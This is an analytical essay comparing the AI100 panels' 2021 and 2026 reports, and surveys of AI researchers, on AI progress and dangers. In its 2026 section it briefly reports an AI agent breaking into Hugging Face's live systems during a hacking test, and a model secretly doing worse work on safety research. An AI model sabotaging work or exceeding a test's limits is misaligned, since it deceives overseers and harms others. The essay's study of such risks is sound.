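The panel groups the dangers of AI under four headings. The first is "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI, which is only a tool, can solve any problem. A system that automates social services, for example, may shut out migrants and others who do not fit its categories. People may also assume that a program is less biased than a person. Amazon dropped a recruiting program in 2018 because the program had learned from past hiring data to rate women lower.

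The second danger is mistaking statistics for justice. Courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and the panel feared that judges would treat the estimate as a fact. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 60% chance of reoffending and the software estimates this correctly. About 40 of them will still not reoffend, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

The data may be skewed as well. The panel cited a study of one American city in which the policing program PredPol predicted a disproportionate amount of crime in poorer and non-white areas. Such an error can last. For example, two districts might have equal crime, but the first gets 60% of patrols and so accounts for 60% of recorded crime. A program that assigns patrols by recorded crime will then send 60% of them to the first district again, repeating the error indefinitely.

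Bias can also be hidden in details that look innocent. An audit of one program for screening job applicants found that it treated being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the two strongest signs of a good employee.

Under the third heading, disinformation, the panel warned that fake videos and automated accounts could destroy any shared sense of what is true and make AI "a tool for fascism". This is its broadest claim about present dangers and has the least support, since the passage contains no figures or specific cases.

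The fourth heading covers discrimination and other risks in medicine. The panel's strongest example was a program from the health company Optum that chose which patients should get extra care. It used each patient's predicted future cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients cost $1,800 a year less than others with the same medical needs, so the program underestimated their needs. The designers had left race out of the data, but this did not help because the fault lay in predicting cost.

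The panel also worried about a skin-cancer program trained mostly on light-skinned patients, and about hospital software that becomes less accurate as medical practice changes. Doctors tended to alternate between ignoring such software and trusting it even when it was wrong. The panel overreached only at the end, when it suggested that biased medical software could contribute to "a loss of human biodiversity".

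### Two sentences on loss of control

The words "superintelligence" and "existential" do not appear in the report's 82 pages. The opening paragraph on dangers has two sentences, about 50 words, on loss of control. In the first, AI100 wrote that as AI systems grow more capable and more embedded in society, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". The second mentions research on making systems depend less on explicit objectives, which are easy to get wrong. The panel then named machines that can spy and kill on a large scale, and moved on to "subtler dangers at present". The panel's summary of its answer does not mention loss of control.

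Alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, gets much more space, but under question 3. The panel called building machines that cooperate with people and share their values perhaps the most inspiring challenge in the field. It treated this mainly as a problem about societies. Even "do not kill" has exceptions that differ between cultures, so the panel thought it naive to look for one set of universal values to program into a machine. It wanted AI systems answerable to courts and other institutions, as people are.

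This is a serious account of whose values a machine should follow. The panel did not discuss what might happen if a very capable machine followed no one's values. It came closest in an appendix note, where it mentioned Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and suggested that designing AI to assist people rather than replace them may be the first step towards keeping powerful systems under control.

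Elsewhere the panel welcomed the public's move away from "Terminator and robot overlord fears" and argued that stories of AI battling humans for dominance hide the people who make the decisions. That criticism is fair, but it does not show that people will always be able to correct their machines.

The universities' publicity had a similar emphasis. Brown University (2021) gave discrimination and deliberate deception as examples of AI's risks. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* drew attention to everyday uses and abuses. Unlike the 2016 report, the 2021 report contained no reassurance about humanity's survival that journalists could quote.

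### Evidence and disagreement

The panel supported its answers with more than 300 footnotes citing research papers, news stories, company blogs and occasionally Wikipedia. It did not explain how it searched for evidence or rate the strength of what it found. Readers can therefore check the cited sources, but cannot tell what evidence the panel overlooked or set aside.

Many of the figures came from the AI Index. Zhang and colleagues list the panelist Terah Lyons on the index's steering committee, along with three people who were on AI100's Standing Committee in 2021. The index was therefore not an outside check on the panel, though this overlap is no reason to doubt a count of investments or publications.

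The panel also applied different standards to different subjects. It looked for an effect on jobs in national data, found none, and called the fears premature. For discrimination and disinformation, it relied on individual cases and warnings. A real case proves that a harm can happen but, like a scenario, does not show how often. The audit of one hiring program is weak evidence about the thousands of others, especially since journalists are most likely to report the absurd ones.

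The panelists thanked Peter Stone, the Standing Committee's chair, for negotiating "clever solutions to the not-uncommon differences of opinion", but they did not describe the differences, publish dissents or identify who wrote which answer. They also thanked the committee for comments on "everything from tone to detailed word choices". Stone had chaired the 2016 panel, so he had an interest in how the new report treated the earlier one.

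In its own answer on human intelligence, the panel reported that groups can be surprisingly insightful when many knowledgeable people contribute independently, without pressure to conform. This suggests a better approach than a negotiated text, which gives readers no access to the members' independent judgements.

### The fourteen months to ChatGPT

AI100 posted a copy of the report to a public archive of research papers in October 2022, only a month before ChatGPT came out.

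The 2021 panel singled out language models, noted that they could write code, and saw "great potential" in chat and summarising. It also warned that their output was unreliable and often offensive, and that few universities could afford to train them. In its answer on care, the panel anticipated a problem with companion chatbots, warning that "artificial sentiment could be deceptive or manipulative". It was thinking of patients and old people, though, whereas the later lawsuits against Character.AI concerned teenagers.

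The panel underestimated how soon the ingredients of a popular chatbot would come together. It expected people to look for niches in which an unreliable model was still useful, but ChatGPT's users tried it on almost any task that involved writing. Part of the reason was a change in training. In January 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained further on human ratings, to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way. The panel was right that making chatbots behave was a major challenge, but it did not foresee that partial success would be enough to create a mass product.

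The panel's forecast about deep learning was wrong. The panel was right that computing power could not keep doubling every few months for ever, but it inferred that researchers would have to return to specialised, hand-designed components. Companies could also spend far more money and get more out of models of a given size.

The wider mix of disciplines did not prevent this mistake. Lawyers and sociologists greatly improved the account of how software harms people, but they had no particular reason to doubt what their computer science colleagues told them about the limits of neural networks. The panel considered language one of the field's biggest advances but did not name GPT-3 in its answer on dangers.

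### Was the focus on present harms justified?

The panel arguably followed the evidence. The question was about the most *pressing* dangers, and in 2021 software was already affecting who got medical care, loans and jobs, while no AI system was close to escaping human control. Officials and companies could act on the panel's examples at once, which they could not have done with a warning about machines that did not exist. The Standing Committee had also asked for a report on everyday life, and the panel had recruited people who knew that subject well.

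The case against the panel is that it repeated the earlier groups' neglect of rare but very large harms. On other subjects it went beyond documented harms and discussed fascism, eventual mass unemployment and universal basic income. A distant danger can also be pressing. If it might arrive in fifteen years and preventing it takes fifteen years of research, the research has to start now. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had published an agenda for such research six years before the report.

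The first argument justifies listing present harms first, but it does not justify giving only two sentences to loss of control, especially since the panel called it a growing concern. The panel could have written that it considered the danger remote and explained why, which would have given later panels something to test.

By 2024, Horvitz and colleagues were recommending research on catastrophic outcomes. But the wording of question 10 is meant to last, and its phrase "most pressing" will keep steering panels towards harms that have already happened. The Standing Committee could correct for this by adding a question about the worst harms AI might plausibly cause and how likely each panelist thinks they are.

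## The same questions again: 2021 and 2026 compared

AI100 published its third panel's report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. The report answers the twelve standing questions again, including the one about pressing dangers, so readers could compare two panels' answers to the same questions for the first time. The most striking change concerns danger. The 2021 panel had welcomed the public's fading fear of robot overlords, but the 2026 panel wrote that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging".

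### The panel and its schedule

Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University chaired a panel of 12, five fewer than in 2021. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) lists Sara Hooker, Toby Walsh and Peter Norvig among its members. Walsh had helped to write the 2021 report, so at least one person answered the questions both times. Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026) names three more members, all working in Germany: Lucie Flek, Iryna Gurevych and Iyad Rahwan.

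Rahwan, who studies machine behaviour at a Max Planck institute, described the writing process in hpd's interview *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“* (2026). Some of the authors met at a conference in Singapore, but they made the most progress at a writing workshop in Oxford early in 2026. Many rounds of comments followed, including some from the Standing Committee, so much of the text was probably several months old when it came out. The panel warned that the report "will be out of date by the time you read it."

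### Six answers side by side

The table pairs six of the 2021 answers with the 2026 panel's main findings on the same subjects. The last column gives the most likely reason for each change.

| Question, in short | 2021 | 2026 | Likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important advances | Language and images above all; self-driving cars have disappointed | Generative AI, built with ever more data and computing power; AI is transforming science, mathematics, software and the creative industries | Larger models kept improving |
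| Prospects for more general AI | Real progress, but still far off | Powerful general-purpose tools are part of everyday life | ChatGPT and its successors |
| Universities and companies | Companies lead, and are drawing researchers out of universities | A few American and Chinese organizations dominate the most advanced work | The cost of training |
| Work and the economy | Very little effect so far | Some fields are changing fast, but national statistics and company returns have not moved | Use spread faster than profits |
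| Governments | Many have strategies, but few have laws | Governance is fragmented, and states increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security | Rivalry between states |
| Most pressing dangers | Too much faith in AI, unfair decisions, disinformation and harm to patients | Hacking, military AI, fake recordings and risks from science fiction, on top of the older concerns | War, and AI that finds security flaws |

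The answer on general AI seems to have changed the most, but the two panels may not have been discussing the same thing. Wooldridge said in a statement quoted by Constantin that "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021. People can use a general-purpose tool for many tasks, but general AI usually means a machine that matches people at nearly all tasks. The 2021 panel could have been right that general AI was far off, even though general-purpose tools arrived within fourteen months.

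A fixed test would make the answers easier to compare. Epoch AI, a research group, published one a week after the report, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If someone repeats the same tasks in 2031, readers will learn more from the change in results than from two panels' impressions of how near general AI is.

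On governance, the 2021 panel thought it too early to write common rules for different industries. The European Union has since written some, but "fragmented" is a fair description of AI governance. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reported that the European Commission gained those powers over the makers of general-purpose models on 2 August. In the United States, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which was law.

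The 2026 panel also found that the public had had little say in how companies develop and use AI. The public was already gaining more say over data centres. Constantin noted that, a week before the report came out, American voters had rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But these votes gave residents no influence over what the models running in data centres do.

### Risks that used to be science fiction

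Earlier AI100 panels often used "science fiction" to describe ideas they did not think worth examining, but the 2026 panel used the term when conceding that some of those ideas had started to become real.

Smith lists this finding tenth among the report's twelve takeaways. In that single sentence, the panel does not name the risks, give evidence or state its confidence. The word "emerging" describes what already exists, so a reader cannot infer from it how likely the worst outcomes are or when they might come.

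The takeaway on cybersecurity is the best clue to what the panel had in mind. The panel called cybersecurity a major area of risk for the *abuse* of AI, meaning people using AI to attack others. It also called cybersecurity a "possible area in which powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms". Nobody has to intend this second kind of harm, so it is much closer to the old stories about machines that escape control. The panel was also much less sure of it, hedging with both "possible" and "might".

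By the autumn there was evidence for the second kind too. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a yearly review of the field, the State of AI Report. According to a Korean summary of the latest edition, *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), an AI agent broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability. An agent that attacks a real company during a test is doing something its developers did not want, but loss of control also requires that people be unable to stop it.

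OpenAI's account of a model that secretly did worse work on safety research came out on 4 November, six days before the AI100 report and surely too late to influence it. The two cases justify the word "emerging" for systems that act against their developers' wishes, but they do not show how likely a catastrophe is, because in both the damage was limited and the developers found out.

In the second half of the same takeaway, the 2026 panel writes that existing ethical concerns "require ever more attention". The 2021 panel had concentrated on such concerns, above all biased software. By putting both halves in one sentence, the 2026 panel avoided presenting attention to old and new dangers as a choice between them. This was sensible, because fixing a biased program in a hospital does not make an AI agent more likely to escape. But money and officials' time are limited, and the takeaways do not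 rank the dangers.

In 2016, journalists had mostly written about the threat to humankind. Constantin put scaling and money first in her story and weapons and deepfakes further down. A Financial Times piece, which Stanford HAI lists as "The Dangers Of AI 'Handoverism'", took up the authors' argument that using AI is a collective choice and that technology does not make it inevitable.

### Hacking and war

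The 2026 AI100 answer includes hacking among the dangers of AI, while the 2021 panel's four headings did not. Much of this difference arose because AI systems became more capable. Constantin reports the 2026 panel's finding that AI systems have discovered serious security flaws in code, and Anthropic's discovery of a weakness in the HAWK signature scheme in July 2026 is an example of what such systems can do. But part of the difference is that the 2021 panel left out a danger others had already described. The AAAI panel warned about AI-assisted crime in 2009, and Brundage and colleagues did so in 2018.

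The finding on military AI has a similar flaw. The panel wrote that military AI had gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation to a transformative force in active conflicts". The drones in Ukraine support the claim about active conflicts. But "hypothetical" describes AI100's own earlier reports, which had said little about war, better than it describes the world. The AAAI panelists already thought in 2009 that robots able to kill on their own existed or soon would.

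### Is scaling reaching its limits?

The 2026 panel credited scaling with the main advances of the previous five years but predicted trouble ahead. By Constantin's summary of the argument, new, high-quality data are running short and computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expected the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

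The 2021 panel had said almost the same about data and computing power, but was wrong about what would follow. Rahwan told hpd that experts underestimated the pace partly because scaling laws proved surprisingly powerful. Researchers had expected to need new scientific ideas, but they could make a lot of progress by scaling up existing ones. Scaling laws cannot be the full explanation, because the 2021 panel had cited them. The panel knew that bigger models would be better, but did not expect anyone to pay for them.

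That history is a reason to doubt the part of the new forecast that is based on cost. Nine days after the report came out, investors bought about $81 billion of shares in Anthropic, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). A company that can raise that much in a day can afford computing power that a professor would consider far too expensive. A shortage of data is harder to solve with money, because people have written a limited amount of good text.

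The panel's positive prediction, that progress would shift towards reasoning, has better support. A model can use more computing power while it answers, for instance by trying a problem many times. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, and a program can recognise a right answer, then the chance of finding one in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10%, twenty attempts give about 88%. The method works best where answers are easy to check, as they are for proofs and much code. This may help explain why mathematics and software development are on the panel's short list of fields that AI is already transforming.

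*AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* reports that the model GLM-5.1 solved 52.5% of a set of 100 programming problems, then 65.5% after researchers changed only its tools, the information it received and the feedback on its work. It also reports that the cost of getting a given score from AI has fallen by about 47% every quarter since 2023. At that rate, the $100 that buys a developer one attempt today would buy about twelve in a year.

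None of this means that progress is slowing. The panel wrote that if the current pace continues, the next five years should bring just as many surprises. The results since publication fit that better than the slowdown a reader could easily infer from the headline on Constantin's story, which had scaling "running out of road". On 24 November, OpenAI settled how few steps a computer needs for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in the standard model of such calculations. Andreas Maier described the result in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026). The panel was right to include mathematics among the fields that AI is transforming, but any list of examples it drew up at Oxford early in the year would have been badly out of date by then.

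### Is AI paying its way?

The panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way." According to Constantin, it found no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics or companies' returns, although spending on data centres and chips had surpassed earlier investment booms. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the American stock market in 2025.

The claim was quickly becoming outdated for companies that sell AI. *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. But higher revenue does not necessarily mean profit, because the costs are enormous. Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025, according to the economics chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index. If those purchases last five years,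 they cost $30 billion a year, excluding electricity and staff.

Generative AI may be worth a lot to users even if it doesn't cover its costs. The same chapter estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in value from it beyond what they paid, up from $112 billion one year earlier. Most of the tools are free or nearly free. Someone who would pay $40 a month for a free chatbot is $40 a month better off, but the seller earns nothing and national output does not rise.

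Businesses have adopted AI widely but not deeply. Stanford HAI found that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025 and 70% used generative AI for at least one business function, while agent use was still at an early stage. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Future Is Still a Choice* quotes Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist on the 2016 panel, as saying he had never seen "such a gap between the capabilities and what's actually on the ground".

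National statistics allow the most direct comparison with 2021, when the panel looked for AI's effect in output per worker and found none. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) gives the growth in output per hour over the year to the third quarter of 2026. That rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years, so by the 2021 panel's test the answer has barely changed.

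The division of income between workers and owners, which also worried the 2021 panel, has changed more. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Many things besides AI affect that share, so the decline justifies a closer look at AI's role but does not yet establish it.

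AI does appear in the statistics as investment. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, helped by investment in AI, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026). A data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, whether or not it ever makes money. So the panel could write without contradiction that AI investment was propping up parts of the economy and that AI's benefits did not appear in the data.

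### What blurs the comparison

Peter Stone called the 2021 questions "a wonderful template for future study panels" when he presented them, GeekWire reported. They work best on subjects with a published measure, such as productivity, because a new panel can look up the same figure. On most other subjects, a reader has to work out how much of the change comes from having different writers rather than from a real change in the answer.

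The two reports have mostly different authors, but the Standing Committee commented on drafts of both. Its influence could have made the reports' answers more alike than the two panels' opinions were, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

The meaning of "AI" has also changed. In its answer on dangers, the 2021 panel mostly discussed programs that score people, such as defendants, job applicants and patients. The 2026 takeaways are mostly about generative AI and systems that act on their own. A worse-sounding list of dangers in 2026 therefore doesn't show that the scoring programs have become more harmful. They may have improved, or the panel may have had less to say about them.

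Answers without numbers are the hardest to compare. In 2021, the panel wrote that losing meaningful control of AI was becoming "more concerning", and in 2026 its successor wrote that science-fiction risks were "emerging". The first panel might have meant a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the second 1 in 20, or both might have meant 1 in 50 and chosen different words. Vague answers also let later readers interpret them generously. Rahwan told hpd that the 2021 report was very positive about the potential for rapid progress and merely failed to foresee ChatGPT's success. But in that report, the panel also wrote that the dominance of deep learning, the technology behind ChatGPT, might be coming to an end.

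AI's progress surprised the panels in both 2021 and 2026. In 2021 Michael Littman, that year's chair, said AI was doing things that people "could only dream about five or 10 years ago", according to Stanford HAI. The 2026 panel wrote that, even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be. Checking predictions more often might help. Benaich grades his previous year's predictions in every edition of the State of AI Report, so he learns within a year which of his assumptions have failed, while AI100 waits five years.

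## Surveys of AI researchers as a check on the panels

The 2009 AAAI panel wanted to explain to the public why AI scientists felt comfortable about the future, but its 25 members had not asked other researchers whether they felt that way. Surveys can show whether most researchers shared a panel's views.

### One poll, two headlines

In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question poll to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions to AI. The poll was for Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and was on the panel writing the first AI100 report. Etzioni quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the Fellows thought "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

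That September, Etzioni presented the result in MIT Technology Review as evidence that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", a description that covered 92.5% of the answers. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about threats, and wrote that his results would equally have supported a headline saying that three-quarters of experts consider superintelligent AI "inevitable".

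Both headlines fit because most of the Fellows count towards both. Six people chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25, and 20 chose never. Etzioni added the 54 to the 20 to get 74 who did not expect superintelligence soon. Dafoe and Russell added the same 54 to the 6 to get 60 who expected it eventually, though they did not necessarily think it inevitable. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years", an answer that could cover both someone very worried who expected superintelligence in 2045 and someone unworried who expected it in 2500.

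Etzioni could infer "no threat" from "not within 25 years" only by also assuming that people can ignore a danger that far away. Dafoe and Russell replied that by the same logic people could ignore climate change. Etzioni's own view was milder than his headline. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was a "reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but neither urgent nor imminent. The two sides therefore disagreed more about when to start preparing than about when the danger might arrive.

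The poll also counts against the AI100 report that Etzioni helped to write. The report's panel doubted that superhuman robots were "even possible", but only a quarter of the Fellows said superintelligence would never come.

Dafoe and Russell pointed to an earlier survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of the respondents, they wrote, saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

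### When researchers expect human-level AI

That earlier survey was part of a larger one from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote to attendees of conferences on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) gives the survey's definition of the AI in question as AI able to do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2040, and Müller and Bostrom reported that experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years later.

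People who attend conferences on general AI probably find it more plausible than other researchers do. The invitation also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have discouraged skeptics from responding.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom used. They also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. They kept most of the wording the same between surveys, so readers can compare results across years.

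| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

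Researchers' forecast date for human-level AI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2021 AI100 panel was therefore not unusual in failing to foresee what was coming, since the wider field had to revise its expectations just as sharply.

A median hides how far apart the individual answers are. Slate Star Codex noted that several experts in the 2016 survey were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a chance of 20% or less by 2100. A panel could not represent both views in a text that all its members agreed on.

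More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists only 63 computer scientists among the panel's 277 experts, alongside economists, industry professionals and think-tank staff. In April and May 2026 the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050.

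The 50% chance by 2050 assumes that it happens at all. The chance of that is 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%, and the even-odds date is nearer to 2057, if the medians can be combined in this way. That is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047, but the definitions and the people differ, so it does not show that experts have become more cautious.

### How much danger they see

The 5% in the table is respondents' median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, assuming human-level AI is built at some point. Because the estimate isn't tied to a date, it doesn't conflict with the 2016 AI100 panel's statement that AI was no *imminent* threat. It does suggest that many of the panel's colleagues would have wanted another sentence about the longer term. In 2023, 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, down from 48% the year before. When Grace and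 colleagues asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, between 41% and 51% put the chance that high, depending on the wording.

The surveys also described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does nearly all research speeds up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly right. The AAAI panel had reported "overall skepticism" in 2009. Opinion may have changed by 2016, or the panel may never have been typical of AI researchers.

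Researchers who take the danger seriously do not necessarily share the public's fears. In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The problem Russell raised is that an advanced machine gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A majority considered this problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, a view close to Etzioni's.

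Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. This may be because people worry more once they learn the arguments, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them.

Forecasters with good track records, known as superforecasters, are much less worried about AI than AI experts are. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for the AI experts. The superforecasters know more about forecasting but less about AI, and neither group's estimate can be checked yet.

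### Who replies, and to which wording

About 85% of the people invited to the 2023 survey did not answer. Among those who did, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could range from about 6%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given that answer, to about 91%, if all of them would have, though neither extreme is plausible. Grace and colleagues paid participants, revealed little about the content in advance, and found that most groups replied at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so activists probably did not dominate the survey.

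Wording is a bigger problem. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the chance of human-level AI by certain years, and the other half for the year in which the chance would reach certain levels. These are two ways of asking for the same opinion, but the first group put a 50% chance 34 years away and the second group put it 17 years away. The dates for "every task" and "every occupation" are about 70 years apart, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. A reader who sees only one of these dates could easily mistake an effect of the wording for what researchers believe.

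The experts' record on dates is also weak. Nobody can have a track record on general AI before it exists, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, but some nearer-term predictions can now be checked. In 2023 researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991.

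The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one recent batch.

Researchers do not always predict that progress will come later than it does. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, respondents later pushed back their forecasts for 15. Short-term forecasts can also do well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants' combined forecast in the project's 2025 exercise was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue.

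### AAAI asks its community about scaling

For AAAI's 2025 presidential panel, the society's president, Francesca Rossi, recruited 24 researchers, including both Etzioni and Russell, to write about 17 topics. AAAI also surveyed its wider community on the same topics and received 475 responses, 67% from academics and about 20% from students.

In the best-known result, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve general AI, according to a summary by the researcher van der Weij. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with forecasts by company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said general AI could come as early as 2026, and noted that such forecasts help justify enormous spending. It concluded that most academics in the field appeared to doubt scaling.

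A survey of 475 volunteers cannot establish that. Respondents also chose which topics to answer, and 55% answered the questions on reasoning while 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. Academics also have a stake in the answers, since few of them can afford to train the largest models and many work on alternatives. Among those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

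The scaling question was about method, not timing. Someone who expected a new idea to produce general AI in 2027 would have answered "unlikely", and so would someone who expected it to take a century. "Current approaches" is also vague. If a language model with a new kind of training eventually qualifies as general AI, respondents who answered "likely" and those who answered "unlikely" could both claim to have been right.

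AAAI also asked about remedies for exaggerated claims. Its *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports that 79% of those who answered on this topic thought public perception of AI did not match reality, but warns that these respondents were self-selected. A majority wanted the community to record predictions about AI and check them regularly, and the AI100 panels could have used such a record.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

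In a Delphi study, experts first answer alone and give their reasons. They then read the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and answer again. Suppose one expert puts a catastrophe at 1%, taking the word to mean extinction, while the others say 20%, with a million deaths in mind. Once she reads their reasons, she can correct the misunderstanding, and any remaining difference is a real disagreement. Nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in person, as members of the AAAI panel did at Asilomar. But experts may also move towards the group's answer just because others gave it, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than agreement in the first.

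For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged how likely each of 24 risks was to cause various levels of harm by 2030, rating only the risks they knew about. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy.

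The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments added no new safeguards. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. The experts thought affordable safeguards would lower that to 12%, and would lower the chance for misaligned AI, the risk closest to loss of control, from about 17% to 9%.

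These numbers are much higher than those in other surveys, mainly because the threshold for harm is lower. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked instead about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly.

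The definition may not explain the whole difference. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion. The median answers imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, less than Saeri and colleagues' experts gave to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. Those experts could count slow damage to democracy or privacy as well as single events. Saeri and colleagues also reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reported medians. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included risk managers, policymakers and staff of government AI safety institutes, many of whom work on AI's dangers for a living.

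Adding the 18 probabilities together would not give the overall chance of a catastrophe. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they all described the same disaster, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated and did not ask for a combined figure.

The experts still disagreed on priorities after three rounds. When each could name three top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Random choice would have given each risk 12.5%.

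## Evidence synthesis, and how methods changed from 2009 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report, a product of the 2023 Bletchley summit, synthesizes published research on general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to reduce them, rather than surveying researchers' beliefs. The UK, which hosted the summit, commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal to chair the report. The UK government (2025) also agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home for the report.

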